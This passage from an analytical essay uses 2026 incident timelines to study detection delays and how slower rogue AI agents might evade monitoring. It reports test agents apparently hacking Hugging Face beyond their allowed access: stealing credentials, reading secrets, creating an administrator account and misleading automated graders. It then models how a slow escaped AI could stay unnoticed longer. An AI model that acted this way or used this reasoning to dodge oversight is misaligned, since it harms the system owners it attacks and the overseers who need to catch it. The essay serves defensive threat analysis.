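OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, and at first neither did Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it wrote that it had not identified the model. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (Willison lists this contact under 16 July.)

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity connected with the package server. Forlini cites a Reuters report that staff began seeing signs over that weekend. The agents' second round had by then lasted eleven and a half days, counting from their renewed internet access on 8 July.

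Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine that hosted the package server and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them solved the hacking problem it had been set. An agent can therefore finish its task after an alert, as the test for a slow AI allows.

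On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to an intrusion into its systems, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

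Full containment took longer still. OpenAI deleted the new administrator account eight hours after an agent created it. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version that had been running with little traffic. They may have overlooked it because of its low activity. If so, this is the closest these records come to evidence that a quiet AI goes unnoticed for longer, though OpenAI does not say it tried to hide or did any harm.

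### Cases that came to light months later

Other incidents were much smaller and went unnoticed for much longer. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The delay was therefore two to four months. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October 2026. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the police later complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

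Neither of these acts caused an obvious failure like the package server's. After the July attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs for misbehaviour. Such a search can uncover an incident long after it ended, and the dates of the Medicare case are consistent with discovery in this way. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

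Even the best-studied attack left evidence that nobody collected for more than two months. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million shortened web links. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers came across some of these links in September while checking whether OpenAI's agents had used a start-up's product in June. The researchers told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September. Hugging Face already knew that the agents had used link shorteners and had found copies of the same code, but it had not found this set of links.

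A slowdown hardly matters for a single act when discovery takes months. If filling in an online form takes 5,000 tokens of reading and reasoning, an agent running at one token per second would need 83 minutes. An AI at s = 100 could have sent the tip to Philadelphia and still had about two months before anyone connected the tip with an AI.

People directed the agents in two other well-known campaigns, so these agents were not rogue. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how hackers the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, then banned the accounts and notified victims over the following ten days. It could do this because Claude ran on its service. An AI running its own weights on hijacked machines would have no provider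 watching it.

The second campaign lasted longer. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an anonymous wiki, describes one person who used two AI services against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks. The security company Gambit disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. If the wiki is right, the campaign was not discovered quickly even though the AI assistance ran at full speed.

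### What made people notice

How long each incident lasted depended heavily on how it was discovered. OpenAI found the compromised package server after noticing damage, though staff had earlier seen signs and set them aside. Hugging Face's own alerts exposed the attack on it, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the activity of 19 July. Where there was no damage and nobody acted on an alert, the agents' actions stayed unknown for months.

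Slowness would affect these routes differently. Agents running at a hundredth of the speed would have sent requests to the package server far less often. If the rate of requests caused the outage, slow agents would have avoided the event that exposed them. If the server failed because requests or files piled up, the outage could have come as late as 800 days after the takeover, instead of eight. The scanning program behind the alert of 27 June would have run just as fast, so it would probably have set off the same alert.

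Searching records afterward cannot prevent a one-off act, however fast or slowly the AI runs, but it could expose an old foothold that a hidden AI is still using.

The larger problem was that people saw signals and did not act on them. OpenAI's team noticed forbidden internet access about 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and responders investigated the scanning 14 days before. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these early signs could have prompted an earlier response. Better sensors would have made little difference at either point, because people already had the information. A dismissed alert is no more dangerous to a slow AI than to a fast one, and may be less dangerous because the next alert will take longer to arrive.

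OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor that reads its agents' reasoning finds something worrying. For a serious alert, on-call staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and reading an agent's reasoning is possible only where the developer still runs the model.

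### Replaying the attack at lower speed

We know enough exact times from the attack on Hugging Face to estimate roughly how long a slower agent would have taken. If the agent was thinking for all of the two and a half days it spent inside, the same attack would take 25 days at s = 10 and 250 days at s = 100. These are upper limits, because time spent waiting for machines would not get longer. The table scales the times of the main steps in the same way, counting from when the agent first took data from production.

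| Step | Actual time | At most, s = 10 | At most, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First production credentials | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 1.8 days |
| First command on a production machine | 11.5 hours | 4.8 days | 48 days |
| Credential for several clusters | 18 hours | 7.5 days | 75 days |
| Last recovered action | About 2.5 days | 25 days | 250 days |

If Hugging Face had still cut the agents off after two and a half days, agents at s = 10 would have stolen some credentials but not yet run a command. At s = 100, they would have stolen their first credentials about half a day before the cutoff. The slowdown would therefore have prevented most of the intrusion, but not the credential theft that made the rest possible.

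A more realistic split between thinking and waiting makes the slow agents somewhat more dangerous. If they spent 41 percent of the time thinking, as the programming agents described earlier did, their whole time inside would last about 12 days at s = 10 and 104 days at s = 100. Agents at s = 10 would run their first command after 2.2 days, just before Hugging Face shut them out.

Alternatively, Hugging Face might have taken longer to notice slower agents. If the daily chance of detection is constant, as assumed earlier, intruders with a median dwell time of 14 days have a 29 percent chance of staying unnoticed for 25 days and practically no chance of lasting 250. With the spies' median of 122 days, the chances are 87 and 24 percent. The company stopped the real agents after two and a half days, sooner than either median, but a single case is weak evidence about which median would apply to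 slower agents.

The slowdown would have made the biggest difference on 19 July. Agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after OpenAI's alert, and responders began the shutdown almost three hours after that. Even at s = 10, with 41 percent of the time spent thinking, the agents would have needed more than twelve hours after the alert to reach the secrets. Responders acting at the same speed would have stopped them before then, if the alert had come at the same point in the agents' work.

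### What the replay assumes

The replay keeps all the agents and slows each of them down. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board in the second round and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A rogue AI short of hardware could not run anywhere near 700 copies of a large model. With fewer copies, the attack might take far longer than 250 days at s = 100. A single copy would not take 700 times as long, though, because many agents repeated each other's work and most of their actions failed.

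The agents also did not choose when to stop. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs ended early on 12 July and that activity fell well before Hugging Face cut the connection. They could not establish why the runs ended. The two and a half days therefore partly reflect how OpenAI scheduled its tests. If every run had continued, the agents might have done more in the same time. In a slowed replay, the same time limits would have ended many runs before the agents achieved anything.

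The replay also assumes that nothing at Hugging Face would change in the meantime. Over 250 days, the company would probably fix some of the flaws and replace some of the stolen credentials for unrelated reasons. The attack began on a Saturday and ended on a Monday. An attack lasting 25 days would include about 17 weekdays, so weaker monitoring at weekends could not protect it for long.

### Why noisy agents are an imperfect guide

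From 11 to 13 July, these agents averaged about 5,000 recorded actions a day inside and around Hugging Face. The stretched attack would have averaged about 500 a day at s = 10 and 50 at s = 100. Hugging Face had trouble because the successful steps were hidden among thousands of failures. At 50 actions a day, an analyst could read every one. But the software caught the intrusion by connecting many weak signals, which is harder when related signals are weeks apart and the oldest logs may be gone.

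Unlike an AI trying to survive, the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test. OpenAI found that some tried to mislead the automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents were cautious in some respects. An engineer at Hugging Face told Forlini that they only simulated the destructive commands they sent to the company's cloud systems, and *Swarm traces* documents attempts to delete evidence. Even so, hundreds of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their developer's own server, which a patient intruder would not do.

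The agents also had advantages that a lone, slow escaped AI would lack. OpenAI paid for their computing power, so they did not depend on hijacked machines whose owners might notice them. They shared what they discovered, and some of the models had trained while the first message board was in use.

All of these cases are public because somebody eventually noticed them. Intense scrutiny after July probably revealed small incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but others may still be unknown. An agent that did one minor thing on a website nobody checked would not appear in the table, whether it ran at full speed or a hundred times slower.
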